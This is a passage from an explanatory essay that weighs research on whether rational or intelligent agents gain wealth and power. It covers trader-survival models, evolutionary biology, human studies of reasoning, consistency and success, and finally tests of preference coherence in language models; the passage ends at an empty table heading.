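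If both have the attitude to risk that corresponds to Kelly's rule, the irrational trader always vanishes. If they are more cautious than that, a pessimist or an extreme optimist vanishes, but a moderate optimist survives and the rational trader vanishes. In an earlier draft, Kogan and colleagues give the exact condition for the optimist to win:

0 < error in the growth rate < 2 × (γ − 1) × σ²

Here γ is the traders' relative risk aversion and σ² is the variance of growth. If γ is 3 and annual growth has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, which is typical of a stock market, the optimist can overestimate annual growth by up to 9 percentage points and still outlast the rational trader. The result differs from Sandroni's partly because the traders consume nothing until the end, so they can't save too little, and partly because total wealth has no upper limit.

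The other finding is that traders who do vanish can go on affecting prices long after they have lost almost all their money. In an example from the draft, a stock will pay something between 0 and 1, and everyone has the same attitude to risk. Measured against a safe bond, the stock costs 0.5. Then a trader with a tiny fortune spends it on claims that pay only if the stock does extremely badly. In those cases he will get nearly everything that exists, and everyone else will get almost nothing. This makes the others value a safe bond much more, so the stock's relative price falls to about 0.25, however small his fortune is. Later work by Kogan, Ross and colleagues links price impact to how much traders' shares of consumption fluctuate, not to how large the shares are.

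Wealth is therefore an imperfect measure of power even in a financial model, because an irrational trader may lose nearly all his money and still affect the prices of everyone else's assets.

### Traders who learn

The bettors discussed so far never change their beliefs. Easley and colleagues compare two ways of learning. A Bayesian starts with a list of possible probabilities for the coin and gives each a weight. She updates the weights after every toss and divides her money according to her average belief. A no-regret learner works without such a list. He adjusts his stakes so that his log wealth never falls far below what the best fixed division, chosen in hindsight, would have given him. This shortfall is called his regret.

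Easley and colleagues prove that a trader survives if and only if her regret stays within a constant of every rival's. If the true probability is among those a Bayesian trader considers, her expected regret stops growing. A typical no-regret learner's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but that is enough to drive him out of the market.

Small errors can cost the Bayesian her advantage. Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.6, but the nearest figure on her list is 0.61. She settles on 0.61 and keeps losing about 0.0002 a round in log wealth, relative to betting on 0.6. A good no-regret learner falls behind at first but, by a rough calculation, overtakes her after a little more than 20,000 rounds, and her share of wealth then shrinks towards zero. The same happens to a Bayesian with the right figure on her list if she randomly gives new evidence slightly too much or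 too little weight, even if the weight is right on average.

She is also slow to notice change. If her list contains only 0.6 and 0.4, and the coin switches from 0.6 to 0.4 after 1,000 tosses, she will need about 1,000 more tosses before she considers the two figures equally likely. Easley and colleagues suggest that she never let the weight of any figure fall too close to zero. Alternatively, she could switch permanently to a no-regret method if her results fall too far behind that method's.

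So a trader who reasons almost perfectly from slightly wrong assumptions loses to one who assumes less, if the contest is long enough. But the first trader would still be ahead after a few thousand rounds, and many real contests are shorter than that.

Copying other people can also help. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection* (2025) models investors who see the same news but disagree about how much it reveals. Those who take account of what other investors believe are the most likely to survive, ahead of those who know exactly how reliable the news is. Conformists do well because selection removes inaccurate investors, which keeps the average opinion close to the truth. Investors who tend towards extreme beliefs do better when there is little uncertainty, and those with mild beliefs do better when there is a lot.

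Rational and less rational traders may also coexist. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) uses replicator dynamics, in which a type becomes more common whenever it earns more than average. Whether the less rational type persists depends on how the types affect each other's earnings and on how their costs differ. For example, suppose a careful trader spends 1 on research and, before that cost, earns more than a careless trader because she profits from careless traders' mistakes. Suppose this advantage equals five times the careless traders' share of the market. Careful traders then become more common when more than 20 per cent of traders are careless and less common when fewer are, so the careless share settles at 20 per cent. At that share both types earn the same after research costs, so the careless traders are not obviously making a mistake.

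Blume and Easley complained in 2008 that economists often choose replicator dynamics because it is familiar, without evidence that people imitate each other in this way. Their objection applies to any prediction about how quickly a real market would reach such a balance.

### Nests and foragers

Descendants multiply much as wealth does, so a strange rule can succeed for the same mathematical reason. Suppose a kind of bird can nest in a valley or on a hill. Only valley nests survive in dry years, and only hill nests survive in wet years. Sixty per cent of years are dry, so a bird that wanted the best chance of raising chicks this year would nest in the valley. But a lineage whose members all did so would die out in the first wet year. A lineage grows fastest if its members choose at random, nesting in the valley 60 per cent of the time and on the hill 40 per cent. Each bird then succeeds only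 52 per cent of the time. Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo used an example of this kind in 2011 to explain why people and animals often match their guesses to the odds, even though they would do better always choosing the likelier option.

Some animals also seem to break the rules of consistent preference. In 2001 the biologist Thomas Waite reported intransitive choices by grey jays, which had to go further into a tube to get more raisins. John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston showed in 2014 that an animal could make intransitive choices while getting food as fast as possible, because the food it can see now may indicate what it will find next.

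Suppose a bird can eat a large fruit, which gives 12 units of energy but takes 6 minutes to open, or a berry, which gives 3 units and takes 1 minute. In a poor season, finding the next meal takes another 9 minutes, so the bird gets 12/15, or 0.8, units a minute by always choosing fruit and 0.3 by always choosing berries. In a rich season, finding the next meal takes half a minute, so fruit yields about 1.85 units a minute and berries yield 2. Nuts, which the bird never eats, appear only in rich seasons. To get the most energy, it will therefore choose the fruit when it sees a fruit and a berry, but the berry when it sees a fruit, a berry and a nut. An experimenter might call this irrational, since an option the bird never takes shouldn't affect its choice between the other two.

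Houston, McNamara and Mark Steer had given the general reply in 2007. Natural selection acts on rules, and a rule that works well where an animal evolved may work badly in a laboratory. The experimenter may also have misjudged the best choice by leaving out something that matters in the wild. On this view, the bird's rule is rational for its wider environment.

The reply is good when someone has measured that environment. If nuts were just as common in poor seasons, it would fail. Without measurements, we could defend any odd choice by imagining a world in which it would have been sensible. Even a successful defence shows only that the rule made sense where it evolved. A bird that keeps reacting to nuts in a cage, where they predict nothing, gets less food than it could.

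### Overconfidence

In 2011 Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published a model in which natural selection makes people overconfident. As National Geographic described it, two individuals can each claim a resource. If only one claims it, he gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one wins the resource. Each claims it if he thinks he is the stronger, but he can misjudge his rival. Johnson and Fowler found that populations tend to become overconfident if the resource is valuable enough compared with the harm from fighting.

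A simple version gives an exact threshold. Let the resource be worth r, and let each side lose c if they fight. Everyone overestimates a rival's strength half the time and underestimates it the other half, always by the same amount. A man who becomes slightly more confident will claim the resource in some extra cases, all against rivals who seem about as strong as he is. Half of these rivals are stronger than he is. They also claim the resource and beat him, so he loses c. The other half are weaker. Half the time they overestimate him and give way, so he gains r. Otherwise they fight and he wins, gaining r − c, which makes his average gain against weaker rivals r − c/2. His average gain over both kinds of rival is half of r − 1.5c, so a little overconfidence benefits him if the resource is worth more than one and a half times what each side loses in a fight.

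This case for irrationality is weaker than it looks. The unbiased man in the model claims the resource only when he believes he is stronger, which is a poor rule if rivals often give way. If he instead calculated his expected gain against a rival who seemed equally strong, he would get the same figure, half of r − 1.5c, and would claim the resource whenever it was positive. He would then take the profitable chance without any false belief about his strength. Overconfidence helps people who follow the crude rule, and selection may well produce it if a bias evolves more easily than the ability to calculate expected gains.

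Johnson and Fowler also limited their conclusion to small-scale conflict. According to Discover's *Overestimating Your Own Abilities May Be an Evolutionary Boost*, they compared overconfidence to our craving for calories, which helped our ancestors but can harm us now. A leader who inherits the bias may be overconfident about wars and banks, where the consequences are very different.

### Distorted preferences

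Selection can also favour agents whose preferences differ from their real payoffs, meaning the money or offspring that determine which types spread. In 2007 Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel proved that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of distortion in a player's preferences, some degree of distortion benefits the player because of how opponents respond. The vineyard owner's vengefulness works in the same way, but this effect doesn't require a threat.

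Suppose two bakers with no costs sell bread in the same town. If they bring a total of Q trays to market, each tray sells for 12 − Q pounds. If both care only about money, each brings 4 trays and earns £16. Now suppose one of them is so proud of selling a lot of bread that each tray feels worth £3 more to her than it earns. She brings 6 trays, and her rival, who knows this about her, cuts back to 3. Each tray then sells for £3, so he earns £9 and she earns £18, which is £2 more than she would earn if both cared only about money.

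If richer bakers open more shops and train apprentices like themselves, her kind of pride will spread. It stops growing when each baker values a tray at £2.40 more than it earns. Each then brings 4.8 trays and earns only £11.52, so selection has left them all poorer than they began. But neither baker could earn more by losing her pride. If she cared only about money, she would earn £10.24, because her proud rival would bring more trays.

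All this depends on rivals being able to tell who is proud. If they couldn't, a rival would bring the same 4.8 trays whoever she faced. A baker who cared only about money would then bring 3.6 and earn £12.96, and pride would die out. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel show that distorted preferences can still persist when others observe them imperfectly, so a rival only has to see the baker's pride well enough for it to change how much bread the rival brings.

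## Measurements of intelligence, rationality and power in people

The proud baker and the over-optimistic trader show how irrational people could prosper, but we need measurements to know how often they do. Psychologists have tested whether intelligent people make fewer errors of reasoning, and economists have tested whether people who choose consistently are richer. Other researchers have compared the test scores of top earners, chief executives and politicians with everyone else's. "Intelligence" in these studies means a score on problems with words, numbers and shapes, which is much narrower than Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as skill at achieving goals in any environment.

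Many of the results are correlations. A correlation is 1 if two scores rise together perfectly, 0 if they have no tendency to move together or in opposite directions, and −1 if one falls perfectly as the other rises. Researchers also measure differences between scores in standard deviations. On a test with bell-shaped results, someone one standard deviation above average scores higher than about 84 per cent of people.

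### Intelligence and errors of reasoning

In seven studies, Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, found that many thinking biases were unrelated to cognitive ability, including framing, the sunk-cost effect, and the preference for certainty that Allais noticed. In a typical framing test, one group of students is told that a medical programme will save 200 of 600 patients, and another group is told that 400 of the 600 will die under the same programme. The first group usually likes the programme better. Stanovich and West found that the framing effect was no smaller among students with high test scores.

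Each student in these studies saw only one version of a problem, and the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, which summarises work by Stanovich's group, limits the claim to studies of this kind. Someone who sees both versions can notice that they describe the same programme, and Stanovich and West found in 1998 that more able students were better at noticing this. So intelligence seems to help people stay consistent once they see that consistency is at issue, but it helps them much less to see that it is.

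More able people also make fewer errors of some other kinds. In another experiment, Stanovich and West found that more able students were less likely to guess each outcome in proportion to its probability, when always guessing the likelier outcome would have been right more often. Stanovich's group reports correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and performance on tasks that involve probability or scientific evidence. But intelligence was almost unrelated to myside bias, the habit of judging evidence by whether it favours one's own side. When the group split a large student sample by ability, the more able half showed no less of this bias on any of 15 political issues.

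Much of this evidence comes from university students, whose test scores vary less than the general population's, and this lowers correlations. If the correlation between intelligence and some reasoning task were 0.5 among all adults, and students' intelligence scores were 60 per cent as spread out, the correlation among students would be about 0.33. The narrower spread can't reduce a strong correlation to zero, though, so it doesn't explain away the findings on framing or myside bias.

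In 2016 Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published a long test of rationality, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking. According to the John Templeton Foundation, its topics include scientific reasoning, probability, financial literacy and beliefs that get in the way of clear thought. Total scores correlated at about 0.7 with cognitive ability, which is surprisingly high given that the researchers had stressed how much the two can differ. Adding up many subtests averages out the luck in each one, and several of them reward knowledge and arithmetic that intelligent people tend to have. Stanovich acknowledges that many of the tasks draw on both thinking and knowledge, so it is hard to tell which one a score reflects.

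Burgoyne et al. (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, asked whether the two are distinct. They gave 331 people several tests of each and used a statistical method to estimate what the rationality tests had in common and what the intelligence tests had in common, excluding the noise specific to each test. The correlation between these two common factors was 0.54. Some of the rationality tests did not reflect the common rationality factor at all, so rationality may not be a single skill.

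By contrast, a twin study by Timothy Bates found rationality and intelligence so closely tied that irrational choices might simply be another sign of lower intelligence, as Dolan (2025) reports in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*. Much of this disagreement is probably about which tasks to include in tests of rationality. Unlike a framing experiment, a puzzle with a tempting wrong answer resembles an item in an intelligence test.

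Even with Burgoyne's correlation of 0.54, about one in ten people two standard deviations above average in intelligence would be below average in rationality, if scores on both are normally distributed.

### A score for consistency

All these tests assume that whoever wrote them knows the right answers. Economists can test for consistency without judging anyone's tastes. Suppose a woman spends £10 on tea and coffee on Monday and £10 again on Tuesday:

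| Day | Tea costs | Coffee costs | She buys | The other day's basket would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £2 | £1 | 4 teas, 2 coffees | £8 |
| Tuesday | £1 | £2 | 2 teas, 4 coffees | £8 |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket and had £2 left, so she seems to prefer Monday's basket. But on Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket, also with £2 left, and she didn't. If she always likes having more tea and coffee, and her tastes didn't change overnight, no utility function can explain both choices.

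The usual measure of how bad this is, the critical cost efficiency index, shrinks her budget until the contradiction disappears. We count her as preferring the basket she bought only if

e × (cost of the basket she bought) ≥ cost of the other basket,

with both costs at that day's prices. Her score is the largest e, from 0 to 1, that leaves no contradiction. When e is 1, the contradiction stands, because £10 is more than £8 on both days. It disappears when e falls to 0.8, since £8 would only just have bought the other basket, and she may like the two equally. Her score is 0.8, which suggests that she could have done as well with a fifth less money. Someone who never contradicts herself scores 1.

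*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also describes an index based on the money pump. A dealer could buy each basket for £8 on the day it is cheaper and sell it to her for £10 on the other day. He would make £4 from the £20 she spends, so her index is 20 per cent.

### Consistency and wealth

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used this score to test whether consistent people are richer. They tested 1,182 adults from a representative panel of the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a person divided a budget between two accounts, buying points that were usually cheaper in one than in the other. At the end, the computer picked a round and paid out one of its two accounts, with equal odds, at 25 cents a point. The average score was 0.881, so people wasted about 12 per cent of their budgets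 on average. High-income people scored 3.3 percentage points higher than low-income people, and the young scored 5.1 percentage points higher than the old.

The main analysis of wealth covered 517 households in which the person who managed the money had taken the test. Among households with similar incomes, schooling, occupations and family structure, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18 per cent more wealth, or about €17,000 for a household with the median wealth of €93,000. Other versions of the analysis gave 15 to 19 per cent.

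Choi and colleagues then tried to make the link disappear. It hardly changed when they allowed for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness, or how long people expected to live. It fell somewhat when they allowed for the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Consistency correlated at only 0.193 with results on this test, so the score was measuring something besides the ability to solve such puzzles. (In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis*, an experiment from 2024 with 308 subjects, people whose choices fitted a utility function also tended to score higher on cognitive tests.)

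Whatever makes people consistent in a test, such as care or attention, may also help them with large decisions. For instance, people with higher scores were more likely to own their homes, and Dutch tax law strongly favoured owners. This explanation is more likely than a money pump, since nobody had been using one to take these households' money.

Someone can get a perfect score and still choose badly. A person who put every point in the first account would score 1, even though that account was often the more expensive one and both were equally likely to pay. Choi and colleagues also calculated a stricter score that penalised such choices. The average on this score was lower, at 0.733, but it didn't help predict wealth once they controlled for the ordinary score.

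The causes could run in several directions. Wealth may buy better schooling and more time to think, and a household may be rich because of an inheritance, which its members' income and education may not reflect. The main analysis also left out 74 households with negative wealth, which might have made some of the worst decisions. An analysis in euros rather than percentages, which could include these households, still found a sizeable but less certain link.

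### Whether the score measures a lasting trait

If consistency is a trait of a person, the same person should get similar scores on different occasions. *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues, 2022) tested this in several datasets with more than 1,600 people in total. It used a measure of agreement that is 1 when repeated scores match perfectly, and by a common standard a value below 0.5 is poor. When 148 people twice did a task in which they shared money with a friend, agreement was between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on how the task was displayed on screen. In the Dutch data, agreement between two halves of the test was 0.503, but it was only 0.158 for a different index, the largest share of a person's choices that are consistent with each other.

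Nitsch and colleagues think the main reason is that most people are about equally consistent, so the test has few differences to detect. Unreliable scores usually make a real link look weaker than it is, so this finding doesn't refute the Dutch result, but it does mean the score is a poor way to tell which of two people is more rational.

Another reanalysis, *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021), used a stricter standard. It measured how close people's choices came to maximising expected utility in three large experiments, including the Dutch one. People who did well on the reflection test came closer. So did people with higher incomes in one experiment, but in the other two, including the Dutch one, the differences between income groups were small enough to be chance. This shows that the link with economic success depends on which standard of rationality we choose. It doesn't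 contradict Choi and colleagues' result, which concerned wealth rather than income.

Chen and colleagues tested whether consistency carries over to ordinary life. They gave 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain a similar task with two accounts, and compared each person's score with the consistency of their meat and vegetable purchases over two years. The average scores were almost the same, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the shop, but individual customers' scores in the two settings were uncorrelated.

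Noise could hide a modest link between the shop scores and the experimental ones. Shoppers' scores in one pair of years correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19 with their scores in another pair. If we assume reliabilities of 0.15 for the shop scores and 0.5 for the experimental scores, even a perfect underlying correlation would appear as about 0.27 (the square root of 0.15 × 0.5). With over a thousand people, Chen and colleagues would have noticed a correlation of that size, so one general skill can't fully explain both scores, but they might have missed a weaker link. In a second experiment, scores for choices about risk, sharing and food did correlate with one another, at 0.25 to 0.41.

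Measured waste also depends on how finely we divide the purchases. Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, analysed the purchases of 1,664 Danish households by day and barcode, and concluded that the average household wasted almost half its day-to-day budget. Chen and colleagues had grouped purchases into monthly totals of meat and vegetables, which suggested a waste of about 5 per cent. Monthly totals hide many bad choices, but daily records may make a household look irrational when it stocks up or wants a different jam.

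Crawford and Pless argue that their measure captures more than noise because it is related to how people feel. Households that reported stress or money worries chose more consistently than others in similar circumstances, perhaps because they watched prices more closely. If worry makes people careful, financial comfort might make them a little careless, which would weaken any link between wealth and rationality.

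### Intelligence among top earners

Other researchers have compared intelligence directly with success, without measuring rationality. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, matched the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their results on a military test of cognitive ability that nearly every young man had to take. Wages generally rose with ability, but above about €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income. Linköping University (2023) adds that differences in prestige among professions such as doctor, judge and member of parliament were also unrelated to ability.

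Keuschnigg and colleagues had predicted a plateau because they expected social background and accumulated advantages to matter most at the top. Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 able men get senior jobs, but only 50 of 1,000 ordinary men do. If one in ten of these senior men then reaches the very top by luck alone, 10 able men and 5 ordinary men get there. Able men make up two-thirds of the group at both levels, although the men at the very top earn far more.

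The plateau may be peculiar to Sweden, or to the Swedish data. Terviö (2023) repeated the analysis in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* with at least 336,000 Finnish men who had taken a similar military test. The Finnish and Swedish curves looked alike for the bottom 90 per cent of earners, but above that point average ability in Finland rose faster and faster. Among the top 1 per cent of Finnish earners, 29 per cent had the highest of the test's nine grades. In Sweden, the share with the highest grade fell steeply near the top of the earnings distribution.

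The very highest wages were recorded as lower than they were in Terviö's data, which should have made the curve flatter, so the steep rise is hard to dismiss. He could not explain the difference between the countries, though one possible factor is that he counted income from running a business as well as wages. Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg then compared Finland with Norway, using data on more than 350,000 men in each country. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the two countries were very similar. Men in the top 1 per cent of earnings scored about one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings, and hardly any of them had very low scores.

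Top earners therefore have roughly the same average ability in all three countries, about one standard deviation above the middle. The dispute is about whether ability still rises with income in the last few steps before the top. The data cover only men in rich countries with good schools and generous welfare states.

A modest correlation is enough to produce that average. Suppose intelligence and earning power both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.375. The top 1 per cent of earners are on average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in earning power, so their intelligence would average 0.375 × 2.7, or about 1 standard deviation above the mean. The top one in a million earners would average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, a level that only about 3 people in 100 exceed. By the same calculation, the most intelligent person in a million would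 typically be only around the top 3 per cent of earners.

Patel argues that extreme power has little to do with intelligence because the cleverest people aren't the most powerful. By this calculation, though, physicists could be missing from the top even if the people there were very clever on average. But the calculation assumes that the correlation is as strong at the top as it is lower down. If the Swedish plateau is real, the richest one in a million may be no cleverer than a typical well-paid engineer.

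### Executives and politicians

Studies of office holders are a better test than studies of pay, because high pay is not the same as power over other people. In a 2018 study, Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer used the military test results of more than a million Swedish men. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability, close to the level of Sweden's other top earners. The military also measured the men's height and had psychologists rate qualities such as persistence and emotional stability. When Adams and her co-authors combined all three measures, the median executive was in the top 5 per cent. Even so, managers who had a better combination but never ran a large company outnumbered the large-company chief executives by more than a hundred to one.

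Patel guessed that extreme power correlates more weakly with abstract reasoning than with height. This looks wrong for large companies, because the executives stood out more for their test scores than for their height. They also stood out in the psychologists' ratings, which fits Patel's broader point that power depends on getting people to work together.

Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues carried out a similar study of Swedish politicians in 2017. Elected politicians scored higher than the population they represented, and mayors and members of parliament scored higher than ordinary local councillors. Politicians also scored higher than their own siblings, so family privilege can't fully explain the difference. But Sweden chooses its politicians in open elections, so we can't assume these findings hold in a country where people inherit power or get it by surviving purges.

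Comparing powerful people only with one another can hide how much ability helped them gain power. Suppose everyone scores 1, 2 or 3 for intelligence and for charm, all nine combinations are equally common, and power equals the sum of the two scores. Across everyone, intelligence and charm are uncorrelated, and intelligence correlates with power at 0.71. If we study only people whose scores add up to at least 5, three combinations remain (2 and 3, 3 and 2, and 3 and 3). Among these people, the correlation between intelligence and charm is −0.5, because anyone who scores 2 on one must score 3 on the other. The correlation between intelligence and power falls to 0.5. So intelligence may have helped people become executives even if a researcher finds that the cleverest executives don't run the largest firms.

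Hardly any test results exist for the most powerful people. In 2006, the psychologist Dean Simonton estimated the intelligence of 42 American presidents from historical records. Such estimates draw on what people read, wrote and achieved, so a president's success may have raised his estimate. They also allow comparisons only among presidents, who are all extremely powerful. Nobody has comparable scores for the many ambitious politicians who never came close to the presidency.

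### Whether power spoils judgement

High intelligence wouldn't guarantee that powerful people decide well, because it protects people only weakly from some biases. In 2018, Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians did no better than other people, and in some respects did worse. They were more inclined to keep funding a failing project because of what they had already spent, and to prefer a policy when the question presented it as the existing one. The way a problem was framed also strongly affected the risks they would take.

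Some of these choices may be less foolish than they look. Voters often punish politicians who abandon a project or change their minds, so sticking with a failing plan can help a politician stay in office. The problems in the test were hypothetical, but politicians who have faced such choices for years may answer out of habit, and so appear irrational even if the habit is a sensible way to pursue re-election.

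The study also doesn't show whether office made these people worse at making decisions, or whether people who decide this way are more likely to run for office. Experiments can show whether power has an effect, because chance determines who gets it. In 2012, Nathanael Fast and colleagues reported five studies on whether power makes people overconfident. In some, people wrote about a time they had power over somebody else, and in another the researchers assigned them to a high-power or low-power role. Those who felt powerful placed too much trust in their own knowledge and lost money as a result. The effect disappeared when the researchers made them doubt their competence in the area where they had power.

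Later attempts to repeat related findings give reason for caution. One well-known result was that people who recalled having power became worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated that experiment in 2016 with more than 3,000 people and found almost no effect. In 2010, Dana Carney and colleagues reported that standing in an expansive pose made people take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues tried this in 2015 with 200 people, about five times as many as in the original study. The posers felt more powerful but took no more risks. Neither replication measured overconfidence, so they don't refute Fast's result. But they suggest that a few minutes of feeling powerful changes people less than psychologists once thought, though they don't show how holding power for years affects people.

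Overconfidence can also lead to power. Cameron Anderson and colleagues found in 2012 that people who overrated their abilities gained more status in groups, because others mistook their confidence for competence. This resembles Johnson and Fowler's model, in which overconfident individuals win resources that cautious ones never claim. If groups regularly promote such people, leaders will be more overconfident than their followers even if power does not affect their judgement.

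Comparing candidates who barely win elections with those who barely lose can separate the two explanations, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Daniel Enemark and colleagues made this comparison among Zambian politicians in 2016 and found that holding office made people more inclined to return favours. A similar study could give narrow winners and losers the problems that Sheffer used. It would still test them alone, whereas a minister decides with officials and advisers, who may catch a mistake or be too frightened to mention it.

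## Tests of whether more capable language models have more consistent preferences

Language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, are a good test of Yudkowsky's prediction that agents will look more consistent as they become more capable. Researchers can give a model the same choice a hundred times with the options in different orders, which they can't do with a government minister. Each conversation starts afresh, so earlier answers can't influence later ones. Researchers can also compare models of very different ability.

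### From answers to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described 500 outcomes, ranging from the model receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked a model which of two outcomes, labelled A and B, it would prefer, and forced a choice by telling it to reply with only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and repeated it with the outcomes swapped because models often favour one letter.

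A model may choose the kayak over a horse on some occasions and the horse on others, so a single fixed utility for each outcome would not fit its answers. Mazeika and colleagues used a random-utility model, which treats each outcome's utility as varying from one occasion to the next along a bell curve. If outcome x has average utility μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), then

P(model prefers x to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ).

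Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and the horse has 0.4 and 0.8. The averages differ by 0.6 and the square root is 1, so the model should choose the kayak with probability Φ(0.6), or about 73 per cent of the time. The researchers find the averages and standard deviations that best match the model's answers, then check how well these predict its answers to other pairs.

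### Fewer cycles in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones, all from 2024 or earlier. They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The more capable models gave firmer answers, utilities predicted those answers better, and circular preferences were rarer. In the largest models, three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle less than 1 per cent of the time.

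A model that answered by tossing coins would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time, so the improvement is large. But some of it may come just from models following their preferences more reliably. Suppose a model ranks x above y and y above z. If it follows this ranking in 90 per cent of its answers, it will produce a cycle about 9 per cent of the time. If it follows the ranking in 99 per cent of its answers, it will do so about 1 per cent of the time, even though its underlying preferences were not circular in either case.

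The evidence on completeness is weaker, because a model that has to pick a letter can't reveal a preferential gap. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a car or $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option was labelled A. It consistently chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They concluded that models use "always pick A" to express indifference, and found that utilities fitted the models' choices much better when they counted such answers as ties. But GPT-4o might have a preferential gap, like the owner of the egg and the album, and keep answering "A" over a range of sums. The three sums in the example are too far apart to distinguish a gap from indifference.

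Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utility a model gave to a lottery matched the lottery's expected utility. Suppose a model's answers give $100 a utility of 2 and nothing a utility of 0. An even chance of each should have a utility of 1, so if the model's answers imply 1.3, the error is 0.3. The average error was smaller in more capable models. The same was true when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves, as when they compared a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election with particular candidates winning it.

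This is the most direct support for Yudkowsky's prediction, but two of the other experiments complicate it. In one, the models evaluated situations that could end well or badly, and were told the probability of each ending. More capable models came closer to valuing each situation by where it would lead. They did much worse at this when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, so that working hard reduced the chance of a promotion. Mazeika and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that models value some things as means to an end. But an agent that calculated from the stated probabilities should have been able to use unrealistic ones too. The models may have relied on what usually leads to success, or they may not have believed the probabilities they were given.

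The other experiment offered $1,000 now or a different sum up to five years later. The more capable the model, the better its answers fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which

present value = amount / (1 + k × delay).

Suppose k is 0.25 per month. An agent values $1,200 in a month's time at $960, so it takes $1,000 now instead. If we move both payments a year further away, it values the $1,200 at about $282 and the $1,000 at $250, so it plans to wait for the larger payment. Twelve months later, it will change its mind and take the $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues did not test for such reversals, and people tend to discount in this way too. But this pattern of discounting leads to inconsistent plans, and it became clearer as the models became more capable.

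### Whether the question creates the preference

In the best-known result from *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparisons among 11 countries with two rating scales. On a four-point scale that forced it to favour one country in each comparison, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. The second scale added a midpoint for "No preference", which GPT-4o chose every time.

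*Randomness, Not Representation* concludes that such answers are largely products of how researchers ask the question. That may go too far. GPT-4o could have learned to give the egalitarian answer whenever one is available, and Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model may deny such a preference if asked outright. The forced answers do show some tendency to favour certain countries, but they don't show that a model that stays neutral whenever it can would sacrifice ten Americans if it were free to decline.

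The two papers also differ on how much wording matters. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels, and put the questions after long extracts of computer code. The rankings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. *Randomness, Not Representation* found that reversing a scale or changing the answer format could shift models' cultural attitudes by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries in human surveys. Both results can be right, because a model will prefer a kayak to an asteroid strike under almost any wording, but a small change in wording can alter its answer when it has only a weak preference.

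Some changes of context give a model a good reason to choose differently. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), every model chose a premium product more often when the prompt suggested pleasure than when it suggested practical use. Calling the purchase a special treat rather than a normal one raised the rate by 248 per cent, which is a reasonable response. Paying with a gift card instead of a bank account raised it by 36 per cent. That is harder to justify if the card could also have bought the ordinary product, though people tend to do the same.

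### Classic axioms and token probabilities

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments by answering "A" or "B". Each investment had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures its risk. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Buchanan and Foster read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly from the open-weight models. For most of the proprietary models, they estimated these probabilities by asking repeatedly.

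They scored each model from 0 to 1 on six indices:

- Completeness: the probability that the model answers with one of the letters on offer. (This is weaker than the axiom of the same name.)
- Reflexivity: how equally it treats two identical investments. The index is 1 minus the difference between the two letters' probabilities, divided by their sum, so a 90–10 split scores 0.2.
- Monotonicity: how often it favours an investment with both a higher return and a lower risk.
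- Transitivity: how often it ranks a above c after ranking a above b and b above c.
- Continuity: how often it passes through a point of indifference as one investment gradually changes from worse than another to better.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how little the odds between two investments change when a third, worse than both, joins the menu. If the odds change by a factor of r, the index is 2/(1 + r), so doubling or halving them scores 0.67.

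Every model scored a perfect 1 on monotonicity and continuity. The table gives the other results and the size of each open-weight model in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
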